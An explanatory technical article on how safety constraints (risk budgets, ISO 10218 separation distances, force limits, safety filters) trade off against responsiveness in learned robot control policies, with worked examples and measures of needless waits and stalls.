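# Balancing safety constraints and responsiveness in learned robot control policies

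## What the conflict between safety and responsiveness is

Many robots now learn their behaviour from recorded examples or by trial and error. Those that work near people usually also follow safety rules, such as keeping a distance, limiting contact force, or stopping when someone comes close. Stricter rules make the robot less likely to hurt someone but can also make it slow down, wait or stop when nothing is wrong, so whoever installs it has to compromise on how strict the rules are.

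Some robot arms work without a fence while a laser scanner watches the floor around them. If someone walking past crosses the edge of the watched area, the arm stops until they have left. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied stops of this kind at two working robot stations. They used a camera to distinguish people dealing with the robot from passers-by, who cause what they call avoidable stops. When fitted to where people actually stand and walk, the protective zone could shrink by about 17%, and productivity rose by 9% on average over the test. The scanner halts an arm whatever software controls it, so the same stops would occur with a learned policy.

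### How a robot comes by its behaviour

A robot's *policy* is the function that turns what it senses into its next action. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions, where an action might be a set of joint positions or motor torques. Engineers can write a policy by hand, or the robot can learn one, usually by imitation, reinforcement, or a combination of the two.

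In *imitation learning*, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the policy until it produces the actions that the person chose in the same situations. This can require little data. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, used 185 short demonstrations, under 20 minutes of recording in all, to teach an arm in a South Korean motor factory to push cables into holes with less than a millimetre of clearance.

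In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. Training then shifts the policy towards actions that bring more total reward. The reward can be as simple as in *Learning While Deploying* (2026), where it is 1 when an attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, gives two practical advantages of imitation over reinforcement learning: nobody has to design a reward, and the robot takes less risk in exploring.

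A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on robot data, mostly demonstrations. Some then add reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts.

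These training methods do not protect bystanders by themselves, so separate safety rules are needed. A robot rewarded with 1 for success gets the same reward whether it passed a person at two metres or at two centimetres. A policy trained to copy people is at best as safe as their demonstrations, and only in situations like the ones they recorded.

### Limits at every moment and limits on average

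A *safety constraint* is a condition that the robot must meet whatever its task. Some constraints apply at every moment, such as keeping the arm at least 30 centimetres from a person. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts these with constraints on the total safety cost that the robot accumulates over a run. Researchers usually model cumulative constraints with a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), in which the policy maximizes reward while keeping its expected safety cost within a *cost budget*, written d.

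That definition limits only the expected cost, so a single run can far exceed the budget. If 99 runs have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 100, the average is 1, which a budget of 1 allows. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its own safety guarantee likewise bounds the average and does not ensure that every run stays within d.

One can also limit the probability that a run contains any violation. Limiting the average number of unsafe time steps per run also limits this probability. If the average is at most 0.02, at most 2% of runs can contain a violation, because each such run adds at least one unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its cost function on this relationship, with a small correction because training gives later steps less weight. However, limiting the probability of a violation does not guarantee an equally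 low average. If 2% of runs contain fifty unsafe steps each, the average is one unsafe step per run.

The kind of safety limit affects how much of the task the robot completes. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that when no violation is acceptable, existing training methods either break the constraint or achieve very little of the task. The paper proposes a new algorithm, so it may slightly understate how well the older ones perform.

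Not every constraint reduces performance. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) trained a legged robot to reach target positions under lunar gravity. Removing all the soft constraints left its accuracy broadly the same but raised the share of time its knees exceeded their torque limit from 0.006% to 13.92%. A conflict arises only when the useful action differs from the permitted one, typically because a person is standing in the way.

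### Three senses of responsiveness

*Responsiveness* can mean that a robot reacts fast, makes steady progress, or does what people ask. A safety measure may worsen one of these without affecting the others.

How fast a robot reacts depends largely on how often it takes new camera images. Most VLAs for robot arms output a short run of future actions, called an action chunk, and take new images only for the next chunk. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that a VLA called π0 computes a chunk in at most 100 milliseconds, but does so only once every 500 milliseconds. Between images, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the worst-case speed that Bajrami and colleagues take from a safety standard, covers 80 centimetres.

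Safety checks can add to the delay, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct decision may then come too late to help. In a simulation in *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026), a safeguard on the VLA π0.5 raised the share of safe time steps from 78% to 100%. The arm moved its bottle successfully in 11 of 30 attempts, against 13 without the safeguard, a difference that could easily be chance. But each chunk took 1.345 seconds to compute instead of 0.071, a slowdown that the task success rate doesn't show.

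Steady progress means that the robot doesn't *stall*, or go through periods when it makes no progress on an unfinished task. A stall may have nothing to do with safety. Kadam and Parsa describe robots that finish one chunk before they start computing the next, so they pause between chunks. Loosening a safety rule would not speed up such a robot.

Doing what people ask is different again, because sometimes the robot should decline. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested robot-planning models on 6,069 instructions that called for abstaining, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0%. Teaching a robot to decline need not make it less useful. In *HazardArena* (2026), a real arm trained only on safe tasks completed hazardous ones in 39.6% of trials. Adding examples of refusal to the training reduced that to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks went from 46.0% to 47.4%. The same paper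 cautions that a low rate of hazardous completions does not prove that the robot recognised the hazard, since it may simply have failed at the task.

### Justified and needless waits

A *needless wait* is a stop or delay that the robot could have skipped without breaking its safety constraint. If skipping it would have broken the constraint, the wait was justified, even if it was annoying.

It can be hard for an observer to tell whether a robot's caution is necessary. Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, filmed delivery robots on pavements in two English towns. In one scene, a robot brakes so hard that its rear wheels lift, a pedestrian swings past, and the robot then turns aside, seemingly needlessly, as if to avoid an obstacle that has already gone. In another, a pedestrian crosses a road while the robot waits much longer at the kerb. That wait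 may also have been needless, or the robot may not have been able to see far enough up the road to rule out a car. The researchers also could not tell when a robot was driving itself and when a human operator had taken over.

A robot's wait is needless if the robot could have gone ahead within its safety constraint, given what it was able to know at the time. This is a fairer test than hindsight, which makes most waits look unnecessary because nothing would have happened. Since the test depends on what the robot could know, better information can turn a justified wait into a needless one, and worse information can do the reverse. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) notes that planners which allow for risk may become overly cautious when they cannot predict well. In a crowd, this can lead to the "freezing robot problem", where no movement looks safe enough.

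Some engineers treat needless stops as faults in themselves. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists false alarms among the hazards of a robot that helps with breast imaging. It traces them to noisy signals, tight thresholds and brief power or network failures, and names loss of patient confidence as one effect. It rates the severity of a false alarm as "annoyance" and that of moving at the wrong speed or angle as "high".

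### A robot that may cross or wait

For example, a mobile robot might repeatedly arrive at a spot where people walk across its path. Crossing in front of them earns a reward of 1 but carries a 0.05 probability of a violation, such as coming too close. Waiting earns 0 and, for now, carries no risk. The safety limit is 0.02 violations per arrival.

If the robot crosses a share p of the time, its average risk is 0.05 × p. Keeping that within 0.02 means p can be at most 0.4, so the robot crosses 40% of the time and waits 60%. (In practice training finds this point by putting a price on risk, the Lagrange multiplier.)

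Suppose the robot now has a sensor that tells two kinds of arrival apart. In 70% of cases, people are far off or walking away, and the risk of crossing is only 0.005. In the other 30%, it is 0.155. The overall risk of always crossing is still 0.7 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.155 = 0.05. But the robot can now cross in all the low-risk cases, which uses 0.0035 of the budget. The remaining 0.0165 lets it cross in about 35% of the high-risk cases, since always crossing in them would use 0.0465. Altogether it crosses about 81% of the time, at the same average risk as before.

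| Robot and rule | Crosses | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor, budget 0.02 | 40% | 0.02 |
| No sensor, budget 0.04 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Sensor, budget 0.02 | 81% | 0.02 |
| No sensor, no single crossing above 0.02 | 0% | 0 |
| Sensor, no single crossing above 0.02 | 70% | 0.0035 |

The last two rows replace the average limit with one that applies to each crossing. Without the sensor, the robot never moves, because it estimates the risk of every crossing as 0.05. With the sensor, it crosses only in the quiet cases. The per-crossing limit may well be the better rule. Under the average limit, the robot with the sensor still steps out in front of some people at a risk of 0.155, because its many safe crossings keep the average down, and those people might object to that.

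The *trade-off curve* is the best responsiveness attainable at each level of risk with a given set of sensors, models and methods. For the robot without the sensor, it is a straight line from never crossing at zero risk to always crossing at 0.05. Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.04 moves the robot *along* this curve, so it crosses twice as often and causes twice as many violations. Adding the sensor *shifts* the curve, so the robot crosses twice as often with no more violations. The resulting crossing rates are almost the same, 80% and 81%, so only the risk column shows the difference between the two changes.

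*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) measures such trades by the safety gained per unit of reward lost. For a robot that always crosses, cutting the risk from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers the reward by 0.6 without the sensor and by about 0.19 with it. The sensor raises the ratio from 0.05 to 0.155 because the robot gives up only dangerous crossings. A robot that has the sensor but ignores its reading still crosses 40% of the time, well below the curve it could reach by using the reading.

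Real results are usually harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues recorded their factory arm and the workers around it during the production of ten motors, then replayed the recording under different safety rules. A rule that stops the arm for anything within a fixed 0.2-metre margin of the table added 23% to production time. Their learned 3D monitor, which slows the arm when someone is near and stops it when someone enters the inner zone, added 9%. This looks like a shift of the curve, but they did not compare how much risk each rule leaves, so some of the gain could be a move along the old curve. For each method in the sections that follow, the question is whether it shifts the curve or only picks another point on it.

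### When stopping is not safe

Waiting can carry risks, though the example left them out and people in the industry sometimes talk as if there were none. In *Are We Safe with Robots?*, Henry Harris-Burland of the delivery-robot company Starship calls a slow stop the worst that can happen if the system fails. That is probably about right on an empty pavement, but a robot stopped in the doorway of a burning building blocks the way out, and a robotaxi that stops in a lane can hold up an ambulance. The stop itself can also cause trouble. When one of the robots that Reeves and colleagues filmed braked suddenly, the pedestrian behind it had to halt abruptly too. Robots can also block a path for reasons unrelated to safety rules. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports on a cluster of robots that set out at the same time and got in everyone's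 way.

Suppose the robot in the example waits in front of an emergency exit, and each wait carries a risk of 0.03. Without the sensor, the robot cannot meet its risk budget of 0.02, because crossing carries a risk of 0.05 and even waiting every time gives an average of 0.03. With the sensor, it can meet the budget by crossing in the quiet cases and waiting in the others, which gives an average of 0.0125.

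## Setting a safe distance and working out what it costs in speed

In the crossing example, someone simply picked the risk limit. People who install industrial robot arms have less freedom, because a safety standard specifies how to calculate the distance an arm must keep from a person. The same calculation gives how fast the arm may move at each distance, so before switching the robot on, they can estimate how much the rule will slow it.

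That standard is ISO 10218. Its second part covers complete robot installations, and the current edition (ISO, 2025) includes most of ISO/TS 15066, formerly a separate specification for people and robots sharing a workspace. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The formulas for separation distance now form a binding annex, and installers must document the response times of their safety functions. ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because whether people can work beside an arm depends on its tool, task and the layout as well as the arm itself.

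ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover service robots or the driving of mobile platforms, so it does not set a safe distance for delivery robots or robotaxis. These machines still need time to react and brake, and most of the reasoning below applies to them too.

### Staying apart or limiting the force

*Speed and separation monitoring* (SSM) slows or stops a robot according to its distance from a person, so that it comes to rest before they can touch. *Power and force limiting* (PFL) allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. For PFL, the standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes between blows, where the body part can recoil, and clamping, where the robot traps the body part against something.

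*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how both rules become speed limits. The PFL limit depends on the permitted force, the stiffness of the body part, and the masses of the robot and the person. It doesn't depend on distance, so an arm under PFL alone moves just as slowly in an empty room. An arm under SSM can run at full speed in an empty room but has to stop when someone comes close. Hartmann and colleagues expect SSM to remain the better choice for many applications that need high speeds.

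SSM is no use for tasks that require contact with a person. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to pick small objects out of a person's palm. A separate layer capped the moving gripper's energy at 0.30 joules, which limited its speed to about 0.8 metres per second. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the force on the hand stayed below 10 newtons, against a limit of 50.

### From distance to permitted speed

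Suppose an arm is moving straight towards a person at speed v when the distance between them is d. If the safety system decides at that moment to stop the arm, nothing happens during its reaction time T, and the arm covers another v·T. It then brakes with deceleration a. Braking takes v/a seconds, during which the arm covers v²/2a. Meanwhile the person may be walking towards the arm at speed v_h, and by the time it has stopped they have covered v_h·(T + v/a). A margin C should still be left over, to allow for sensor errors and for a hand reaching in. The distance is therefore sufficient if

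d ≥ C + v·T + v²/2a + v_h·(T + v/a)

Solving for the highest speed that satisfies this gives

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T)² + 2a·(d − C)) − a·T − v_h

When the result is zero or less, the arm must not move towards the person at all.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use this formula as the standard rule against which they test their controllers. They set C to 0.25 metres, T to 0.15 seconds, a to 2.5 m/s² and v_h to 1.6 m/s. The first column of speeds below uses those values, and the other two columns each change one of them.

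| Distance | Person approaching, T = 0.15 s | Person standing still, T = 0.15 s | Person approaching, T = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s | 2.61 m/s | 0.74 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s | 2.15 m/s | 0.37 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s | 1.60 m/s | 0 |
| Arm must stop at | 0.49 m | 0.25 m | 1.05 m |

(The formula needs v_h as a positive number. Parma and colleagues introduce it with v_h below zero for an approaching person, and anyone who entered −1.6 would allow the arm 3.76 m/s at one metre instead of 0.56.)

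The rule limits the arm's speed mostly because it assumes that the person might walk towards the arm while it stops. At a distance of one metre, this assumption accounts for 60 centimetres, the arm's own movement for 15, and the margin C for the remaining 25. If the system can confirm that the person is standing still, the arm can move almost three times as fast.

The faster setting requires assurance that the person will keep standing still. The arm needs 0.79 seconds to stop from 1.60 m/s. In that time, someone who sets off at walking pace can cover 1.26 metres, which is more than the distance between the person and the arm. A camera that measures only the person's current speed would therefore not be enough to justify the faster setting.

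Doubling the deceleration to 5 m/s² raises the permitted speed at one metre from 0.56 to 0.91 m/s, but the arm still has to stop when the person is 0.49 metres away, because that distance, C + v_h·T, doesn't depend on braking. A shorter reaction time improves both figures. Cutting T from 0.15 to 0.10 seconds allows 0.67 m/s at one metre and lets the arm keep moving until the person is 0.41 metres away. If more accurate sensing justified a margin ten centimetres smaller, the permitted speed at one metre would be about the same, at 0.66 m/s.

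These improvements let the installer run the arm faster with the same clearance, keep the old speed with more clearance, or gain some of each. Assuming that people move more slowly also raises the permitted speed, but it improves the trade-off only if they really do. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum human speed of 0.8 m/s because the working space is small. With its other values, and assuming even braking, the required separation is about 0.35 metres, compared with about 0.53 metres at the usual 1.6 m/s. The shorter distance may be reasonable for someone seated at a bench, but it depends on nobody lunging.

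The inputs can also change after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds while its brakes weaken and its sensing becomes less certain. The required separation rises by 0.956 metres to about 2.86 metres, and the brakes account for 0.70 metres of that increase. A person standing two metres away would have been far enough away before but is now much too close, though nobody has changed a setting. An installer who measures T and a only once, on a new robot with a light load, may set too short a distance.

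### Whose reaction time counts

T depends on the system that stops the robot. In many installations, that is a laser scanner or light curtain connected to a separate safety controller. A policy that takes half a second to respond then adds nothing to T, and a faster one would not let the arm work any closer to people. If only the policy can stop the arm, its full delay counts toward T. ISO allows safety functions to be in the robot, in a separate protective device, or in both, so which case applies depends on the installation.

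The delay would matter a lot for current VLAs. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the VLA π0.5 takes to compute its actions. It found that 99% of requests finished within 57 to 132 milliseconds, depending on which of four graphics cards was used, and that optimised software reduced this to between 18 and 66. It puts the figure at about 73 milliseconds for a computer that fits on a robot, and 218 for a distant cloud server, of which 200 is an assumed network delay. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) measured 150 milliseconds for π0.5 and 206 for the smaller SmolVLA, so a model's size is a poor guide to its speed on a given set-up.

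Computing the actions takes up only part of a robot's reaction time. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) timed the other steps on a real system. A camera image takes about 50 milliseconds to reach the computer, the model takes 62, and the arm takes another 15 to start following a command. The model therefore accounts for just under half of the total, which is roughly 127 milliseconds.

Action chunks often add the longest delay. In *vla.cpp* (2026), an arm running SmolVLA carries out 25 actions at 20 per second, then waits for the next chunk. On the fastest of four software set-ups, a request for a chunk took 0.11 seconds. If someone steps in just after the camera has taken its image, the arm can't react until that request finishes, the 25 actions run for 1.25 seconds, and the next request finishes, which takes about 1.47 seconds in all. With T at 1.47 seconds and the other values from Parma and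 colleagues, the arm would have to stop whenever anyone came within 2.6 metres. Few workshops could accept that, which is a good practical reason to use a separate safety controller.

A separate controller is harder to arrange for a robot that has to keep its balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) places a light curtain around a walking humanoid. The curtain triggers the stop, but the time the robot takes to stop depends on its balancing policy and where it is in its stride, so the policy still lengthens the safe distance. The relevant standard assumes an approach speed of 1.6 m/s for a person walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand, so each extra tenth of a second of stopping time moves the curtain out by 16 to 20 centimetres. Nobody has certified this part of the reaction, so the paper uses the worst measured stopping time. It also has to restrict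 where the humanoid may walk, because the robot could approach the curtain from the other side.

Even when a separate controller handles stopping, a slow policy makes the robot less responsive. Wen and colleagues simulated an arm placing a bowl on a plate that moved at 0.1 m/s. The arm succeeded in 71.5% of attempts with no delay and 40.5% with a 100-millisecond delay. The success rate for picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the target was almost still, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points.

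Because of the delay, the target has moved by the time the arm acts on the image, and an arm that pauses to compute falls behind. Computing the next chunk of actions while the arm is still moving removes the pauses. Wen and colleagues found that this raised the success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% at a delay of 200 milliseconds in a task where the arm drops an object into a moving basket.

### Predicting what the person will do

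The standard rule assumes the person is always walking toward the arm. Parma and colleagues instead use a camera to estimate the person's position, speed and acceleration. From these, their controller predicts how close the arm and the person would get if the arm began an emergency stop now, and it limits the arm's movement to keep that distance above C. It does this with a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach an unsafe state. The controller updates this prediction 500 times a second, assuming that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop.

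The tests compared two versions of the controller with the standard rule. The first version lets the robot leave its planned path freely to avoid the person. The second mainly slows the robot along the path and lets it leave only within set bounds. The standard rule keeps the robot on the path and can only slow or stop it. All three controllers repeated the same pick-and-place route for 15,000 simulated seconds, next to the same recorded human movements.

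Under the standard rule, the arm completed 41 laps, about one every six minutes, and reached all of its waypoints. The version that mainly slows down completed 789 laps and reached 92.91% of its waypoints. The version that dodges freely completed 994 laps but reached only 62.91%, and its evasive swings took it into the operator's workspace. A missed waypoint in a pick-and-place task may well mean a part left behind, so the lap count overstates the dodging version's performance. Weighted by the share of waypoints reached, the dodging version completed the equivalent of 625 full laps, and the version that mainly slows down completed 733.

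Either way, the gain over 41 laps is very large, but it can't all be credited to prediction. Both new controllers were also allowed to leave the path, and a standard rule with the same freedom might have done much better than 41 laps. The recorded person must also have been close to the arm much of the time, since the standard rule held it to 15% of its normal speed on average. In a factory where people pass by only occasionally, there would be far less waiting to eliminate.

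It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reduced safety. The simulation results cover only laps, waypoints and speed, which don't show how close the arm came to the person. The published recording from a real arm includes moments when the predicted separation was below the threshold and the arm was still moving towards the person. This happened when the person moved faster than the controller had predicted and the arm could not reverse quickly enough. The arm was already braking or turning away at those moments, and it usually began to retreat soon afterwards. But the mathematical guarantee claimed in the paper holds only while people move as predicted and the arm can physically carry out the controller's commands.

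Parma and colleagues suggest increasing C to allow for such errors, which would lose some of the speed gained. Under the standard formula, raising C from 0.25 to 0.35 metres reduces the permitted speed at one metre from 0.56 to 0.46 m/s. A fair test would adjust C until each controller came equally close to people, then compare how many laps each completed.

### Allowing contact that cannot injure

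SSM is most restrictive when people work right beside the arm. With the values above, it permits 0.25 m/s at 0.70 metres and less at shorter distances. An arm that kept to a fixed contact speed of 0.25 m/s would be faster inside 0.70 metres and slower outside. A controller could switch between the two rules at that distance, and some systems do something similar.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a system that also accounts for the kind of contact that could occur. Before each small movement, it calculates everywhere the person and the arm could reach while the arm makes the movement and then brakes. If these regions do not overlap, the arm may proceed. If they do, the system checks whether the arm could trap a body part against a table, a wall or another part of the arm. It can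 rule this out if, for example, the gap is wider than the body part or the arm is moving away from the surface. It then checks the arm's energy against the limit for the kind of contact that could occur. If the movement fails this check, the arm carries out the last braking movement that passed.

The kind of contact matters most for sharp tools. When an edge strikes a hand, the system allows 0.375 joules if the hand can move away but only 0.02 joules if it is trapped. For an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, the value calculated for one of the collision tests, these limits correspond to speeds of roughly 0.42 and 0.10 m/s. A system that cannot distinguish the two kinds of contact has to use the lower speed everywhere.

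To compare the rules, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and fastening screws, and simulated a robot arm with a sharp tool working in the same space.

| Rule | Progress compared with an unrestricted arm |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
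| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield, sorting contacts by type | 92.5% |

The jump from 6.8% to 59.2% is the clearest shift of the trade-off curve in the table. Both rules are meant to stop the arm before anyone can touch it, but the second uses better information about where people are. The further rise to 92.5% involves a different safety standard, because SARA shield lets the arm touch people while it is moving. Whether that counts as equally safe depends on whether one accepts the energy limits, and a worker who is bumped several times a day may not care that each bump was within the limits.

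The people in the recordings worked beside an arm that was switched off, so they had no reason to keep out of its way. With a moving arm, the results were similar, at 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the rule that prevents contact. In separate collision tests with a force sensor, no measurement exceeded its limit.

The guarantee holds only if the system can measure the person's position to within a known error, which required a motion-tracking system in these experiments. It also requires that nobody move faster than 1.6 m/s or actively push into the arm. The assumption about pushing seems weaker in practice, since someone reaching for a dropped screw may push into the arm.

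### Giving the robot something else to do

An installer can also leave the safety rule alone and arrange the work so that the rule slows the robot less often. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their robot arm put small items into any of four boxes while a person packed, inspected and refilled nearby, and it slowed in steps as the person got closer. A neural network trained on about 90 minutes of ordinary operation predicted how much the arm would slow down on the way to each box, given where the person was and what they were doing. The robot then chose the box with the smallest predicted slowdown.

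The network requires only the slowdowns that result from the safety rule, not the rule itself. This helps because manufacturers often hide the details of their safety functions, and a wrong guess can make tasks take longer. In simulation, a scheduler trained on distance thresholds that were 20% too large took 19.3 seconds per task, compared with 17.7 for one trained on the right thresholds and 20.1 for choosing at random.

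On the real arm, the average task took 18.6 seconds, about 25% less than the 24.7 seconds it took when boxes were chosen at random. When the boxes filled up and left the robot fewer options, the reduction was about 19%. Choosing the box farthest from the person barely helped, at 24.5 seconds, because the person had often moved by the time the arm got there.

This improves the trade-off without changing the safety rule, so it is probably the easiest improvement to justify to a safety inspector. It requires a robot with several useful things to do and a person whose work follows a pattern. In the experiment, the operator also pressed a button at the start of each operation so that the robot knew what they were doing. The time savings do not account for this small extra task.

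## Measuring needless waits alongside safety

Faroni and colleagues' scheduler saved time without changing the safety rule, so task time alone was enough to show an improvement. Most changes, however, affect both speed and risk, so a shorter task time may mean fewer needless waits or a robot that takes more chances. Telling these apart requires measuring speed and risk, and having a way to decide which waits were needless.

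### What the common measures miss

Researchers usually test a robot in many runs, called episodes, and calculate a few measures from the logs. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), which grew out of a symposium on robots that move among people, recommends about twenty measures. The table shows those most relevant to needless waits. The definitions of freezing rate and safe success rate come from *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026).

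| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing rate | Share of time steps with speed below a low threshold | Whether the robot had a reason to stop, and whether it stopped once or many times |
| Timeouts | Runs that hit a time limit before the goal | Any wait that fits within the limit |
| Time to first movement | Delay between an instruction and the first movement | Stops after the robot has set off |
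| Completion time | Time from instruction to finished task | Where the time went |
| Mean speed scaling | Actual speed as a share of planned speed, averaged | Detours at full speed |
| Intervention rate | Share of actions that a safety filter changes | How large each change was, and whether it was necessary |
| Safe success rate | Share of runs that reach the goal with no collision | How long they took, and why the others failed |
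| Collisions per episode | Contacts per run | Near misses, force, and how far the robot travelled |

A time limit can hide a lot of waiting. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) ran a wheeled robot among real people 320 times in a 4 by 5 metre area, with a 60-second limit. At the robot's top speed of 0.6 m/s, even crossing the area diagonally takes about 11 seconds, so the robot could stand still for about 49 seconds and still count as a success.

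Failed runs make completion times hard to compare. Trepella and colleagues average only successful runs, which makes sense because a failed run never finishes, but this can make a robot that gets stuck look faster. Suppose one robot takes 20 seconds on easy runs and 60 on hard ones, for an average of 40. Another takes 20 seconds on easy runs and times out on every hard one, so its average is 20. Including failed runs can also mislead, because a robot that crashes after five seconds looks quick. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) includes them and warns that lower times alone do not show greater efficiency.

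Average speed scaling can also mislead when it is taken along the path, and the time average is a better guide to delay. An arm that covers half its path at full speed and the other half at a tenth of that speed has a mean speed scaling of 55% along the path. But it takes 5.5 times as long as an unrestricted arm, so its mean over time is 18%.

The safe success rate depends heavily on what counts as safe. Zhang and colleagues count collisions. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, count any breach of the task's safety constraint, and in one of their tasks an arm breaches it by moving at all when a collision is possible. Without a safety filter, their real arm completed 79% of its tasks on average, but its safe success rate was 0% because every run contained a breach. With the filter, both figures were 80%, so the plain success rate alone would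 have shown almost no benefit from the filter.

### Deciding what counts as a stall

Counting stalls in a log requires an exact rule for when they begin. The usual rule is that a robot has stalled if it moves less than a threshold ε for longer than a time T. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to the change in an arm's joint positions.

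Both settings affect the count. For example, a delivery robot's two-minute log might contain six half-second pauses while the robot computes, three 3-second stops for people crossing, and 20 seconds of creeping at 0.04 m/s behind a slow walker.

| ε | T | Stalls | Time stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m/s | 0.3 s | 9 | 12 s (10%) |
| 0.02 m/s | 2 s | 3 | 9 s (7.5%) |
| 0.05 m/s | 0.3 s | 10 | 32 s (27%) |
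| 0.05 m/s | 2 s | 4 | 29 s (24%) |

The robot behaved identically in all four rows. A sensible ε is slightly above the speed the sensors report when the robot is parked. T should probably be longer than the pauses the robot's software always produces, with those pauses listed separately. The rule should also ignore very brief movements. Otherwise one noisy reading splits a 3-second stop into two 1.5-second stops, and neither is counted if T is 2 seconds.

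Different robots may need different settings for detecting idling, which makes their results hard to compare. Chen and colleagues used three settings. For a real robot hand, they counted two time steps of near-identical commands, about a tenth of a second, as idling. For one simulated policy, the robot had to stay almost still for 200 steps, or four seconds. They found idling in 22.3% of that policy's failures, compared with 84.9% for another simulated policy with a different threshold. If those counts used the same settings as the rest of the work, the four-second requirement may explain part of the gap.

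Speed is also an imperfect measure of progress. An arm holding a part steady while a worker fastens it is doing its job, whereas a robot rocking back and forth in a doorway is getting nowhere. For robots with a destination, the 2023 guidelines suggest also counting failures to get closer to the goal within a set time. This would flag the rocking robot, but it can also flag a robot taking a necessary detour.

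### Measuring the effect on a human partner

When a person and a robot share a task, the robot's waits can delay the person too. Researchers measure *human idle time* and *robot idle time*, the shares of the task in which each does nothing. They also measure *functional delay*, the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) notes that this delay is negative when the robot starts before the person has finished.

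Several of these measures go back to Hoffman and Breazeal's *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (2007). They had 32 people build carts in a simulated factory with a robot that either reacted to them or learned to anticipate their next step. Average building time did not differ significantly, but people rated the anticipating robot's contribution to the fluency of the work at 5.7 out of 7 and the reactive robot's at 4.1. Looking for what people might have noticed, Hoffman and Breazeal found that functional delay totaled about 10 seconds per cart with the anticipating robot and 15 with the reactive one, while human idle time was no different.

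There is only fairly weak evidence that these measures reflect what people feel. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, compared them with viewers' ratings of simulated teamwork. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, report that human idle time and functional delay correlated with those ratings, but robot idle time did not. Oddly, viewers rated the team as more fluent when the human idled more, perhaps because they saw the idling as a chance to rest.

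Weiss and colleagues then showed videos of a real robot arm to about 50 people per measure, and most ratings did not change with the timing. The clearest effect was that the team seemed less fluent when both partners were idle together more often and active together less often. The differences between videos were small and viewers weren't losing their own time, so the effect on real co-workers could be stronger. The HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) records tests of the reliability and validity of Hoffman's questionnaire, but none of its factor structure, meaning whether its questions group together as intended.

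Robot idle time is a poor measure of needless waiting unless it is broken down by cause. In an assembly task in *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the robot was idle for 30.83% of the time, largely because the person had not finished. That figure also includes time when the robot was looking at the scene. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) mentions rules that prevent collisions as another cause of idle time.

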